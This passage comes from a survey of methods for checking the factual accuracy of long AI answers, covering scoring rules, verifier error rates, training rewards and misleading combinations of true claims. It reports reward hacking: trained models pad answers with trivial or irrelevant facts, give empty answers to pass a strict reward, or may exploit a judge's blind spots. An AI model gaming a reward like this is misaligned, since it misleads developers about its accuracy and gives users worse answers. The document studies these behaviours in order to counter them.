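Rewarding faithful steps added about two points to both measures here without reducing accuracy, and the pattern held for all four versions of the format on all three datasets. When training rewarded final answers, faithfulness rose on two datasets and fell by less than a point on the third. When a model has the documents in front of it, reading them correctly is often the easiest way to get the right answer, so rewarding right answers also encourages faithful steps. A model trained to answer from memory has no documents to read, which may be why Atmakuru and Goyal's results look worse.

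Gains of two points are small enough that they could be variation between training runs, and Liu and colleagues tested no model larger than 7 billion parameters. Their smallest model, with half a billion parameters, couldn't handle the full format and answered almost no questions correctly.

The same judge, Qwen3-30B-A3B, supplied the reward and the faithfulness scores. Liu and colleagues therefore had two people assess 500 of the trained model's chains on MuSiQue. Averaged over the four checks, the judge agreed with them 93% of the time. The counts for whether the documents support the reasoning are more revealing:

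| | Judge fails the chain | Judge passes the chain |
|---|---|---|
| People fail the chain | 83 | 25 |
| People pass the chain | 17 | 375 |

The judge caught 83 of the 108 chains that people failed for unsupported reasoning (about 77%) and wrongly failed 17 of the other 392 (about 4%). A model trained against the judge for long enough could come to specialise in the errors the judge misses, though there is little sign of that so far. Overall, the judge failed 20% of the chains and people failed 21.6%, so its average score is close to right even though many of its individual verdicts are wrong.

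### Whether the written steps are the model's real reasons

These checks compare the steps with documents, but they don't establish that the model reached its answer by those steps. A model may have seen Spielberg's biography so often that it produces "Cincinnati" immediately, then writes a chain that the passages fully support. Pham and colleagues call agreement with the documents "context faithfulness" and agreement with the model's own decision process "process faithfulness". A chain can have either one without the other. If the model settled on Cincinnati because it took Lucas for the director, a chain that names Lucas describes the model's process accurately, even though he is the wrong director. Liu and colleagues likewise limit their claims to the written text.

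If the documents are accurate and support every step, and the conclusion follows from those steps, the answer is correct however the model arrived at it. Process faithfulness matters more for predicting whether the model's next answer will be correct than for checking this one, because a model that doesn't rely on the steps it writes may produce equally convincing steps for a wrong conclusion.

Testing whether a model's answer depends on its written steps requires an intervention, for example changing a step and seeing whether the answer changes. SAFE (2026) does something close to this when its verifier makes the generator rewrite a step. Final answers improved as a result, so the steps or the feedback on them must have influenced at least some of the answers. This evidence comes from models that write one step at a time under supervision. When a model produces its whole explanation in one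 go, the answer may depend much less on that explanation.

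## Turning many claim verdicts into a verdict on the answer

Checking a long answer produces a verdict for each claim or step, but a reader deciding whether to trust the answer, or a developer comparing two models, needs a single result. Several rules can combine the verdicts, and the choice of rule often changes which of two answers is rated better.

### Scoring the same answer under three rules

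The rule behind FActScore is the share of claims that the evidence supports:

share supported = S ÷ C,

where C is the number of claims in the answer and S is the number of supported ones. Min and colleagues average this share over a model's answers and skip the questions that the model declined to answer. ChatGPT declined about 14% of their requests for a biography, while an older OpenAI model declined almost none, so they recommend reporting the refusal rate and the number of claims next to the score. The rule also gives every claim the same weight, which makes a wrong release date as costly as a wrong drug dose.

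A model can get a perfect share by writing one safe sentence. SAFE (2024) introduced a score called F1@K to prevent this, and Song and colleagues adopted it for VeriScore. It combines the share supported, here called precision, with a measure of how much the answer covers:

recall = S ÷ K, or 1 if S is larger than K

F1@K = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

K is the number of supported claims at which an answer counts as complete. An answer with no supported claims scores 0. When S is at most K, the formula simplifies to 2S ÷ (C + K).

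The strictest rule accepts an answer only if every claim or step in it is valid. The table shows all three rules applied to the *Jaws* paragraph, which contains nine claims, one of them wrong, and to two shorter versions of it. The table uses K = 12.

| Answer | Supported | Share supported | F1@12 | All valid? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The full paragraph | 8 of 9 | 89% | 0.76 | No |
| The paragraph without the claim about *E.T.* | 8 of 8 | 100% | 0.80 | Yes |
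| "Steven Spielberg directed *Jaws*." | 1 of 1 | 100% | 0.15 | Yes |

The share of claims that are supported suits a reader who wants to know how much of a text to believe, or a developer comparing models that write answers of similar length. F1@K suits comparisons on open-ended requests, where users want detail and a one-sentence reply would be a poor answer.

The strict rule suits chains of reasoning, because one bad step can ruin the conclusion. Suppose a system writes that Jeannot Szwarc directed *Jaws*, that Szwarc was born in Paris, and that the director of *Jaws* was therefore born in Paris. Two of the three steps are valid, since Szwarc was born in Paris and the conclusion follows from the steps before it. An average would therefore give the answer 67%, even though it is wrong. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) describes a training reward for multi-hop questions that adds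 the average of the step verdicts to a reward for the right answer. Averaging reduces the penalty for a false step as the chain gets longer, although the step does the same damage to the conclusion.

The rules also encourage guessing to different degrees. Suppose the writer of the full *Jaws* paragraph adds a claim with a 50% chance of being true. This lowers the expected share supported, because 50% is below the current 89%. Under the strict rule, an uncertain claim can never help. But the new claim raises the expected F1@12 slightly, from 0.76 to 0.77. While S is below K, adding a claim raises the expected score whenever its chance of being true is more than half the current score, or 38% here. A developer who wants cautious answers should therefore be careful about ranking models by F1@K.

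Choosing K is another difficulty. Song and colleagues use the median number of claims in all the models' answers to a given kind of request, so adding wordy models to the comparison can lower the other models' scores. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) call K semi-arbitrary and report the number of supported claims instead.

*FactAlign* (Huang and Chen, 2024) sets K at 100 and trains a model to prefer answers with an F1@K score above 0.75. Even an answer with no errors needs at least 61 claims to pass that threshold. When training on individual sentences, it prefers a sentence only if the evidence supports every claim in it. Its printed formula for recall counts all the claims in an answer, including unsupported ones, so F1@K scores from different papers may not be comparable even when K is the same.

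### How length changes the meaning of an error rate

All three rules treat the verdicts as correct, but the verifier makes mistakes. The effect of these mistakes on the result depends on how long the answer is.

An audit of entity labels by Obeso and colleagues (2025) supplies realistic error rates: a sensitivity of 80.6% and a false alarm rate of 15.8%. Suppose a check with these rates runs on an answer with 40 claims, of which 4 are wrong:

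| | Number of claims | Expected number of flags |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims | 4 | 0.806 × 4 = 3.2 |
| Correct claims | 36 | 0.158 × 36 = 5.7 |
| All claims | 40 | 8.9 |

The check flags 22% of the claims as wrong, but only 10% actually are. About a third of the flagged claims are real errors, so someone who follows up every flag will spend most of their time on correct claims.

At least one false alarm is almost certain. If the verifier's mistakes are independent, the chance that it passes all 36 correct claims is 0.842³⁶, or about 0.2%, so the chance of at least one false alarm is 99.8%. For a correct answer with a single claim, it is 15.8%. The table shows how quickly the risk grows for answers that contain no errors at all:

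| Claims in a fully correct answer | Expected false alarms | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 15.8% |
| 5 | 0.8 | 57.7% |
| 10 | 1.6 | 82.1% |
| 20 | 3.2 | 96.8% |
| 40 | 6.3 | 99.9% |

A check that is tolerable on short answers would therefore reject practically every long answer under the strict rule, with or without errors. To keep the chance of a false alarm on a correct 40-claim answer at 10%, the verifier would need a false alarm rate of about 0.26% per claim, about 60 times lower than 15.8%. This may partly explain why Magomere and colleagues found that checks did little better than chance on Copilot's long answers.

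Counting the flags works better than rejecting an answer at the first one. With these error rates, a fully correct 40-claim answer gets 6.3 flags on average, and one with four errors gets 8.9. Both counts typically vary by two or three, so they overlap, but the count still separates the two kinds of answer with an AUC of roughly 0.79, compared with 0.82 for the same check on single claims. The cut-off has to rise with the answer's length, because eight flags, which is unremarkable for 40 claims, would be a strong sign of errors in an answer with 10.

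Longer answers also tend to contain a larger share of errors. Min and colleagues found that facts later in a biography were less accurate than earlier ones. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested three explanations for the decline: early errors that lead to later ones, the difficulty of handling a long text, and a shortage of facts that the model knows well. They concluded that the last was the main cause. A developer who measures a model's error rate on short answers will therefore probably underestimate it on long ones, even if the check makes no mistakes.

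### Correcting the reported error rate

When the verifier's error rates are known, a developer can work back from the reported share of errors to the true share. The formula comes from medical screening, where a test also misses some cases and raises false alarms. Rogan and Gladen (1978) published it in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*. The reported share of errors is

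reported = sensitivity × true + false alarm rate × (1 − true),

and solving this for the true share gives

true = (reported − false alarm rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false alarm rate).

For the 40-claim answer, this is (0.223 − 0.158) ÷ (0.806 − 0.158) = 0.10, which is the right figure.

The correction estimates how many claims are wrong but doesn't identify which ones, and it is unreliable for a single answer. Even if mistakes are independent, the number of flags on such an answer typically varies by about 2.3 either way. After the correction, the estimate of 10% is therefore uncertain by about 9 percentage points either way. Averaging over 100 similar answers reduces the uncertainty to just under 1 point.

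#### When the verifier's mistakes come in clusters

A verifier's mistakes on the same answer, like failed searches, are unlikely to be independent. If a topic is poorly covered, or a rewriter inserts a wrong name, many true claims can fail the check together.

Clustering doesn't bias the corrected average, but it makes individual answers much harder to interpret. Suppose the web covers the topics of 80% of answers well, and the false alarm rate on those is 5%. On the other 20% it is 59%. The overall false alarm rate is still 15.8%. Each answer again has 40 claims and 4 errors:

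| Coverage of the topic | Reported errors | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Good (80% of answers) | 12.6% | −5% |
| Poor (20% of answers) | 61.2% | 70% |
| Average of all answers | 22.3% | 10% |

The estimate is right on average but badly wrong for every answer, and for most answers it is an impossible negative number. The chance of at least one false alarm also falls, from 99.8% to about 87%, because the false alarms are concentrated in fewer answers.

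Clustering also means that 40 verdicts on one answer carry less information than one verdict on each of 40 answers. To estimate the uncertainty of an average, a developer should treat the answer, not the claim, as the unit. Otherwise the average will look far more precise than it is.

#### When the false alarm rate changes

A more serious problem arises if a developer measures the false alarm rate on one kind of answer and uses it to correct the results on another. In the next table, the developer always assumes a rate of 15.8%, while the actual rate on the new answers varies. The true share of errors stays at 10%.

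| Actual false alarm rate | Reported errors | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 15.3% | −1% |
| 10% | 17.1% | 2% |
| 15.8% | 22.3% | 10% |
| 22% | 27.9% | 19% |

Each extra percentage point of false alarms adds about 1.4 points to the estimate. Changes in sensitivity matter much less here because few of the claims are wrong. If sensitivity dropped from 80.6% to 70%, the estimate would fall only from 10% to 8.4%.

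Long answers give plenty of reasons for the false alarm rate to change, including vague claims, failed searches and inferences that no single document states. The biographies that Min and colleagues labelled by hand show such a change. They compared the human labels with automatic estimates from two verifiers, both of which used retrieved Wikipedia passages. One was ChatGPT. The other paired a small LLaMA model with a test of how likely the claim's words were given the source, and accepted a claim only if both agreed. The figures below are shares of unsupported claims:

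| Who wrote the biographies | Human labels | LLaMA pair | ChatGPT as verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 57.5% | 58.9% | 52.4% |
| ChatGPT | 41.7% | 41.3% | 34.9% |
| PerplexityAI | 28.5% | 38.4% | 27.7% |

The LLaMA pair's estimate is almost exactly right on the first two rows and 10 points too high on the third. If the pair's error rates had been the same for all three writers, the estimate would have moved in proportion to the true share. From InstructGPT to ChatGPT, the true share fell by 16 points and the estimate by 18. From ChatGPT to PerplexityAI, the true share fell by 13 points but the estimate by only 3. No single pair of error rates fits all three results, so one correction would not have worked for all three writers, even though they had the same task and the verifier used the same source.

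A checker can also get the total right while getting individual verdicts wrong. Min and colleagues found that ChatGPT was the better verifier of individual facts, but most of its mistakes were accepting unsupported claims. The LLaMA pair made more mistakes, but on two of the three sets its wrong acceptances and wrong rejections largely cancelled out. A developer ranking models might reasonably prefer the LLaMA pair for those sets, but ChatGPT's verdicts would be more useful to a reader who wants to know which sentence is wrong.

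### Inflating the score with trivial or repeated claims

A model can raise its score without making its answer more accurate. Suppose it adds ten trivial claims to the *Jaws* paragraph, such as "*Jaws* is a film" and "*Jaws* has a director". The share of supported claims rises from 8 of 9 (89%) to 18 of 19 (95%). F1@12 rises from 0.76 to 0.97, because the trivial claims also count towards completeness. F1@K penalises answers that are too short, but it rewards padding even more than the simple share does. Only the strict rule gives the same verdict as before, because the claim about *E.T.* is still false.

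Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CORE*, tested how far this can go. They trained copies of Mistral 7B, a small language model, to write either trivial or repetitive biographies. They did the same with GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019. Their remedy, Core, is a filter that a developer can put between the splitting step and the verifier. The table gives the share of supported claims with and without it:

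| Biographies | FActScore | FActScore with Core |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, normal | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Mistral, trivial | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Mistral, repetitive | 78.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2, trivial | 82.2% | 0.7% |
| GPT-2, repetitive | 35.4% | 5.4% |

Without the filter, GPT-2 scores 28 points higher than a normal Mistral biography by stating the obvious. Repetition helped GPT-2 less, probably because a model has to get at least one fact about a person right before it can repeat it.

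Core first gives each claim a weight for how informative it is. The developer lists statements that are true of almost any subject, such as "this person exists" and "this person is famous". A trained model then estimates how probable the claim is given each of these statements. The weight is

weight = −log(the highest of these probabilities),

so a claim that is nearly certain gets a weight close to 0, and a surprising one gets a high weight. The program then selects the set of claims with the largest total weight under two conditions. No selected claim may entail another, which removes repetitions, and at least a chosen share of the claims must follow from the sentences they came from, which removes bad splits. The verifier judges only the selected claims.

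The weights also help when a writer games the score by covering every possibility. "The coin landed heads and tails" splits into one true claim and one false claim, so it scores 50%. Core can instead keep the combined claim, which is false.

In another test, Jiang and colleagues took normal biographies, made about half of the supported claims false, and added trivial or repetitive sentences. With enough padding, the corrupted biographies got a higher FActScore than the originals, but this never happened when Core was used.

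The filter also lowers the scores of honest answers. On medical questions, the score of Mistral's normal answers fell from 83.4% to 71.3%. Jiang and colleagues had no human labels for the correct score, so the drop could mean that the normal answers contained padding or that the filter removed useful claims. They also don't claim that Core stops every trick. An answer full of accurate, informative facts about the wrong subject would pass the basic filter, although a developer can add a relevance test to the weights.

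### When the score becomes a training reward

Padding matters more when developers use a score to train a model, because training reinforces whatever raises the score most easily. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues describe an answer from their early experiments in which the evidence supported nearly all of the claims but hardly any of them addressed the question. When asked who Leon Wildes was, the model replied that he was an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were hard to find, and then gave a long list of correct facts about immigration law.

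Their reward adds three terms:

reward = F ÷ (T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × B.

F is the number of supported claims and T is the total number of claims, both counted with a faster version of VeriScore. The logarithm rewards detail but gives less credit for each additional claim. B is 1 if a language-model judge prefers the answer to one from a reference model, and 0 otherwise. The weight λ sets how much detail counts, and μ sets how much relevance, as measured by B, counts. A response in the wrong format gets −1.

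They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with different combinations of these terms and tested it on six sets of questions. The last column shows how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's, so 50% means no change in quality.

| Terms in the reward | Share supported | Supported claims per answer | Preferred to original |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
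| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

The model with the highest share of supported claims and the second-highest number of them wrote the least useful answers. Someone looking only at the two factuality columns would have chosen it. Adding the judge lowered precision by about 2 points compared with the precision reward alone, but raised answer quality back above the original's. Giving detail more weight brought the padding back.

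No humans validated these results, and VeriScore supplied both the reward and the final factuality scores, although with different underlying models. Some of the gain could come from claims that VeriScore tends to accept. The relevance column is better evidence, because a small Llama model judged relevance during training and GPT-4o judged it afterwards.

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) uses a strict rule instead. A response gets 1 if the verifier finds no contradiction between it and the retrieved documents, and 0 otherwise. The verifier checks the whole response without splitting it into claims.

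The method requires only that no document contradicts the response, so a true claim that the search can't confirm does no harm. Contradictions are also much rarer than missing support, as Song and colleagues' labelled claims showed. This partly avoids the risk that false alarms add up over long answers until the verifier rejects every response in a group. The model would learn nothing from such a group, because every response would have the same reward. However, the method doesn't penalize a false claim on a subject the documents don't cover.

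Chen, Asai and colleagues compared the strict reward with a VeriScore reward on Qwen3-8B. The table shows the average share of incorrect claims in long answers, along with the score on AlpacaEval, a test of how often a language-model judge prefers a model's answers to general requests:

| Training | Incorrect claims | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 54.7 |
| VeriScore reward | 40.6% | 42.2 |
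| Strict reward | 37.5% | 53.9 |

In biographies, the strict reward cut the average number of claims from 30.0 to 13.6 but the number of correct claims only from 8.8 to 8.6, so the model mostly dropped wrong claims. The comparison is somewhat unfair to VeriScore, because the paper describes the VeriScore reward without a relevance term, and Chen, Kulikov and colleagues had found that answers needed one to stay useful.

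A model can also game a strict reward by saying very little. "I don't know" contradicts nothing, so it earns the full reward. Chen, Asai and colleagues prevent this by penalising the model for departing too far from its original behaviour. When they made the penalty too weak, the model wrote short, uninformative answers. A yes-or-no reward doesn't prevent gaming by itself. When they converted VeriScore to 1 or 0 with a cut-off of 50%, answer quality still fell.

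A reward can also start from what a good answer should contain. In Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforced Informativeness Optimization for Long-Form Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, a program extracts short facts from the retrieved pages and merges them into a checklist. The basic reward is

coverage = checklist facts in the answer ÷ all facts on the checklist.

Trivial statements and facts about another subject earn nothing unless they are on the checklist. But a longer answer can cover more items, so the program reduces the reward once the length l passes a limit l₀:

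reward = coverage × exp(−k × ((l − l₀) ÷ τ)^m),

where k, τ and m control how steeply it falls. When Wang and colleagues removed this reduction, the answers grew longer while the reward hardly changed. On LongFact, a set of requests for detailed answers, recall of the expected facts was 72.8% with the reduction and only 56.2% without it. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) likewise combines a checklist of facts with a length penalty, and adds a model of human preferences to keep the answers readable.

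The coverage formula has no direct penalty for false claims. An answer could cover every item on the checklist, add three false claims, and lose nothing if it stayed within the length limit. In the tests, the trained model did hallucinate less than the alternatives, perhaps because it was given the retrieved pages and copying from them was the easiest way to cover the list. The formula would do less to discourage false claims from a model answering from memory.

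### Deleting claims until the rest is probably correct

Instead of scoring an answer, a program can delete its doubtful claims. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, do this with conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns a confidence score into a cut-off with a known failure rate. The procedure is as follows:

1. The developer collects a sample of questions and model answers, splits the answers into claims, and has people label each claim as correct or not.
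2. A program gives each claim a confidence score. This could be the verifier's score, or how often the claim turns up when the model answers the same question again.
3. For each answer, the program notes the score of the most confident false claim, or 0 if there is none. Deleting everything up to that score would leave only correct claims.
4. The program sorts these n scores from low to high and takes the one in position (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up. Here α is the failure rate that the developer will accept.
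5. In each new answer, the program deletes every claim that scores no higher than this cut-off.

Suppose there are nine labelled answers, their scores in step 3 are 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.35, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, and the developer accepts a failure rate of 20%. The position is 10 × 0.8 = 8, so the cut-off is the eighth score, 0.6. If the false claim about *E.T.* scored 0.4, the program would delete it from the *Jaws* paragraph, along with any true claim that scored 0.6 or less.

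The method guarantees that

probability that every remaining claim is correct ≥ 1 − α.

The guarantee holds because the new answer also has a most confident false claim, and its score is equally likely to take any of the ten places in a joint ranking with the other nine. The method fails only if that score ranks ninth or tenth, which has a probability of 20%. Ties can only make failure less likely. The ranking treats each answer as one unit, so mistakes within an answer can cluster in any way without affecting the guarantee.

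It does need the new answer to be exchangeable with the labelled ones, meaning that the order in which they were drawn doesn't affect the probabilities. Drawing all the questions at random from the same source and answering them with the same model would satisfy this. Labelling short answers and then applying the cut-off to long ones would violate it, because a long answer has more false claims and so a greater chance that at least one scores high. If each false claim has a 5% chance of scoring above the cut-off, an answer with one false claim fails 5% of the time, and an answer with four fails about 19% of the time if the scores are independent.

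The guarantee is also an average over answers. A 90% success rate could mean 98% on well-known films, which make up five-sixths of the questions, and 50% on obscure ones. The guarantee covers only the claims left after deletion, so an empty answer counts as a success. Mohri and Hashimoto report that they could guarantee success rates of 80% to 90% on biographies, short factual questions and maths problems while keeping most of the original text. If the confidence score is bad at separating true claims from false ones, the guarantee still holds, but the program has to delete many correct claims to remove the false ones.

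Deleting claims one at a time can damage a chain of reasoning. In the *Jaws* example, the program might delete "Steven Spielberg directed *Jaws*" and keep "so the director of *Jaws* was born in Cincinnati". The remaining claim is true, but the reader no longer has the reason for it.

*Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (Rubin-Toles et al., 2025) therefore uses a stricter definition of success. Each remaining step must be correct and must follow from the question, accepted background facts and earlier steps that also remain. The program represents the answer as a graph that links each step to the steps it relies on. It then chooses among parts of the graph that keep each step together with everything it relies on, so deleting Spielberg's name would also delete the conclusion about Cincinnati. The cut-off comes from labelled examples, as before.

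The guarantee is now that the whole remaining chain is correct and complete in this sense with probability at least 1 − α, again for new problems exchangeable with the labelled ones. On maths problems, Rubin-Toles and colleagues reached 90% correctness under this definition while keeping at least 80% of the original claims. Most of what a step needs in maths is already written down, but a multi-hop answer also depends on what the search found, so the labelled examples would have to come from the same search system and document collection.

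## Errors in how true claims are combined, and in what is left out

Under the usual scoring methods, a long answer gets full marks if the evidence supports every claim in it. Such an answer can still mislead by combining true claims in a way that suggests something false, or by leaving out a fact the reader needs. In each example below, the individual claims are true.

| Relation | Answer | False conclusion |
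|---|---|---|
| Order | Spielberg decided to keep the shark mostly out of sight. The mechanical sharks broke down. | He made the decision before the breakdowns. |
| Cause | The producers dropped Dick Richards because the mechanical sharks broke down. | The breakdowns cost Richards the job. (He had gone before filming began.) |
| Contrast | Spielberg directed *Jaws*, but *Jaws 2* made money. | *Jaws* didn't make money. |
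| Reference | *Jaws* is a 1975 thriller about a shark. Richard Kiel played Jaws. | Kiel played the shark. (He played a James Bond villain of the same name.) |

If the splitter keeps the word "because", the verifier might catch the error about Richards. In the examples of order and reference, the false conclusion comes only from putting two sentences side by side, so the splitter has no such word to keep.

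A better verifier doesn't solve this, because the score is the share of claims that are supported. Two answers that split into the same claims get the same score, even if one presents the events in reverse order.

A verifier can score well on common test sets without relating one fact to another. In *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had GPT-4o mini write out the reasoning needed for 24,000 examples from nine datasets. Most examples only required finding the evidence in the text, and few required combining several sentences or working with numbers.

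### True events in a misleading order

*Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) introduces MontageLie, a benchmark of such errors. In its opening example, Mike is violent towards Amy, she breaks up with him, and she later goes out with John. A reordered version describes the same events but puts the outing with John first, so that it seems to have provoked the violence and the blame shifts to Amy.

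The benchmark starts from 1,303 long texts with correct summaries, about half of them television transcripts and half literary works. The texts average 4,200 words and the summaries about 260. For each summary, Zheng and colleagues made misleading versions as follows:

1. GPT-4o mini breaks the summary into a list of events in chronological order.
2. A program shuffles the list by a chosen amount.
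3. GPT-4o mini writes a new summary by adding the shuffled events one at a time. The prompt states each time that the new event happened after the earlier ones.
4. The model also rewrites the true and false summaries with a different narrative technique, such as a flashback. A checker therefore can't rely on the order of the sentences alone.

The amount of shuffling is

shuffle degree = pairs of events in the wrong order ÷ all pairs of events.

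Five events form ten pairs. Swapping two neighbouring events puts one pair out of order, which gives a degree of 0.1, and reversing the list puts all ten out of order, which gives a degree of 1. The easy level uses degrees from 0.80 to 0.90, medium 0.55 to 0.65, hard 0.30 to 0.40, and extreme 0.05 to 0.15. Small changes are harder to detect because most of the story is still in the right order.

Two people reviewed 200 of the false summaries, 50 at each level. They judged that at each level, at least 98% kept the original events intact and at least 96% changed the meaning.

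Each checker then scored how well the summaries matched their sources. The table gives AUC multiplied by 100, so 50 is chance level. DoveScore is Zheng and colleagues' own proposed fix.

| Checker | Easy | Medium | Hard | Extreme | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore, claim by claim | 50.85 | 51.06 | 50.24 | 49.65 | 50.45 |
| AlignScore, sentence by sentence | 56.51 | 56.89 | 56.82 | 56.30 | 56.63 |
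| Qwen3 32B, whole text | 65.80 | 65.80 | 63.13 | 59.24 | 63.49 |
| GPT-4o mini, whole text | 68.77 | 66.39 | 63.17 | 58.57 | 64.23 |
| DoveScore | 69.06 | 68.27 | 65.80 | 57.87 | 65.25 |

FActScore performs at chance, as expected, because it ignores order. AlignScore performs slightly above chance but probably isn't detecting order, because it does no better on near-total reversals than on small changes. Its score may reflect wording differences introduced by the rewriting. ROUGE-1, which counts shared words and ignores their order, scores 53.96 on the same texts.

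The two whole-text judges get worse as the changes get smaller, so they seem to be somewhat sensitive to order. But even the better one ranks a false summary above a true one in roughly a third of comparisons.

That result probably understates what a whole-text judge can do. The judges were told to rate whether the source supports the statements in the summary, with no mention of order. They also had to give a single score from 1 to 5 with no written reasoning, and a scale that coarse produces many ties. Model size matters too. Qwen3 rises from 50.90 at 1.7 billion parameters to 63.49 at 32 billion. The judges date from 2024 and early 2025, and a current model prompted to check chronology could do much better.

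The benchmark also covers only English-language stories, where much of the plot depends on order. An encyclopedia article can often list its facts in any order without misleading anyone. The model was also instructed to make these errors, so they may not resemble those AI systems make by accident.

Newer models have trouble putting their own reasoning in order. *Beyond Final Answers* (2026) compares the steps models write when answering questions about images with reference chains of steps. GPT-5 mini had the best combined score for including the right steps and ordering them, but 44% of its steps that matched the reference were out of sequence. Some of these may be harmless, since the steps of a valid argument can often go in more than one order. A model that writes steps out of order might also still notice that fault in someone else's text, which the test doesn't measure.

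### Adding order to the score

DoveScore keeps the split into claims but adds a test of order. A language model sorts the claims into events, such as "Dr. Lin submitted her resignation", and descriptions, such as "Octopuses have three hearts". It checks each one against the source. It then lists the correct events twice, once in the order in which they happen according to the source and once in the order in which they happen according to the answer. The score is

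DoveScore = α × E × O + (1 − α) × D,

where E is the share of events that are correct, D is the share of descriptions that are correct, and α is the share of all claims that are events. O is 1 minus the shuffle degree between the two lists.

Suppose an answer contains four events and two descriptions, all true, but one of the six pairs of events is in the wrong order. Then O, the share of pairs in the right order, is 5/6, and the DoveScore is 4/6 × 5/6 + 2/6, or 0.89. Its FActScore would be 1. If all four events were in reverse order, the DoveScore would fall to 0.33.

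With the same underlying model, DoveScore had a mean AUC of 65.25, compared with 50.45 for FActScore. It beat AlignScore, the best of the existing fine-grained methods, by more than 8 points. But it beat the single whole-text prompt by only 1 point and did worse than that prompt at the extreme level. DoveScore's main advantage is that it could show a reader which events are out of order, which may justify the extra calls to the model.

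The formula helps explain the weak result at the extreme level. It gives every pair of events the same weight, whether or not their order matters to the story. Twenty events form 190 pairs, so swapping two neighbours lowers O only to 0.995, even if the swap changes who started a fight. A single mistake by the model that sorts the events could easily hide a difference that small. Zheng and colleagues say this model is the part that most needs further work.

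### One biography made from several people

A shared name can produce a similar error. One Dick Hanley on Wikipedia is a swimmer born in 1936, and another is an American football figure who died in 1970. Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, show a biography by a Llama model that attributes both dates to one man. The biography's FActScore is 100%, because each fact has a page that supports it.

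Adding the full name to every claim doesn't help here, because both men are named Dick Hanley. Checking a claim requires knowing which one it is about, and that depends on the rest of the biography.

Chiang and Lee's modified score, D-FActScore, first groups the facts that a reader with no outside knowledge would take to be about the same person. It then finds the one Wikipedia page that best matches the group and checks the whole group against that page alone:

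D-FActScore = facts supported by their own group's page ÷ all facts.

The Richard Kiel example works the same way if we group facts about one film instead of one person. Suppose an answer states that *Jaws* is a 1975 thriller, that Steven Spielberg directed *Jaws*, and that Richard Kiel played Jaws. Separate pages support all three claims, but the page about the film supports only two, so grouping lowers the score from 100% to 67%. If the answer had made clear that Kiel's Jaws was a Bond villain, the claim about him would form its own group and pass.

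To find out how often models merge people, Chiang and Lee collected 500 names that several people on Wikipedia share, with an average of 4.6 people per name. They gave each model the top five passages from a search for the name and asked for a biography. Human annotators then scored 100 biographies from each of three models:

| Writer | FActScore | D-FActScore | People a reader would count | People actually described |
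|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3 | 92.1 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Llama 2 13B | 94.8 | 78.4 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| Tulu 2 13B | 91.9 | 83.2 | 1.3 | 1.7 |

ChatGPT usually wrote about two people and made clear that they were different. Llama's answers looked like a biography of one person but often combined facts about more than one. The new score also reverses the ranking of Llama and Tulu. Llama tended to copy sentences from the passages, so its claims were well supported, while Tulu copied less but was better at distinguishing between people.

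An automatic version of the score ranks the three models in the same order as human raters do, but is more lenient. For Llama, the gap between FActScore and D-FActScore is 8.9 points with the automatic version and 16.4 with human raters. A developer could use the automatic version to compare models, but not to measure the true rate of merging.

The models date from 2023, and every name in the test was ambiguous, so the rates don't apply to ordinary biographies. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) suggests that combining claims into prose usually doesn't introduce errors. In its pipeline, a small Llama model merged biographical claims into paragraphs that should have been entirely factual. The paragraphs scored 94.4% for factuality in one setting and 92.7% in another, and in a sample of 20 texts with errors, merging was the cause in only 5. But if claims were scored one at a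 time, as is usual, the score would have missed errors in order, cause or reference.

Outside Wikipedia, it is harder to distinguish people who share a name because there may be no single page for each person. Chiang and Lee give the example of a doctoral student whose name appears on a LinkedIn profile and several pages of publications. Before a program can check the student's biography, it has to work out which of these pages belong to the same person.

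### Facts that the answer leaves out

Suppose someone with a stomach ulcer asks what to take for back pain and is told that ibuprofen relieves it and that pharmacies sell it without a prescription. Both claims are true, but the answer omits the warning that ibuprofen can make an ulcer bleed. An evidence check passes the answer because it verifies only the claims that are there.

F1@K roughly accounts for missing content by penalising answers with few supported claims. But it doesn't specify which claims an answer needs, so a sentence about the history of ibuprofen would raise the score as much as the warning.

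To measure omission properly, a check needs a list of the facts that a good answer would contain, like the checklist that Wang and colleagues used for their reward. Recall is the share of the list that the answer covers. If the list for the ulcer question has five facts and the answer gives all but the warning, its recall is 80%. The developer could give the warning a weight of 4 and each of the other facts a weight of 1, which would lower recall to 4 ÷ 8, or 50%, and better reflect the danger of omitting it.

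Making the list of what a report should include is the hard part. *DRBench Pro* (2026) names four sources for such lists in tests of research reports: expert reports, Wikipedia, generated criteria and research graphs. Each has weaknesses. An expert report reflects one person's choice of what to include, and another expert might reasonably choose differently. A model that generates the criteria may overlook the same facts as the model under test. A list built from a search will lack whatever the search missed.

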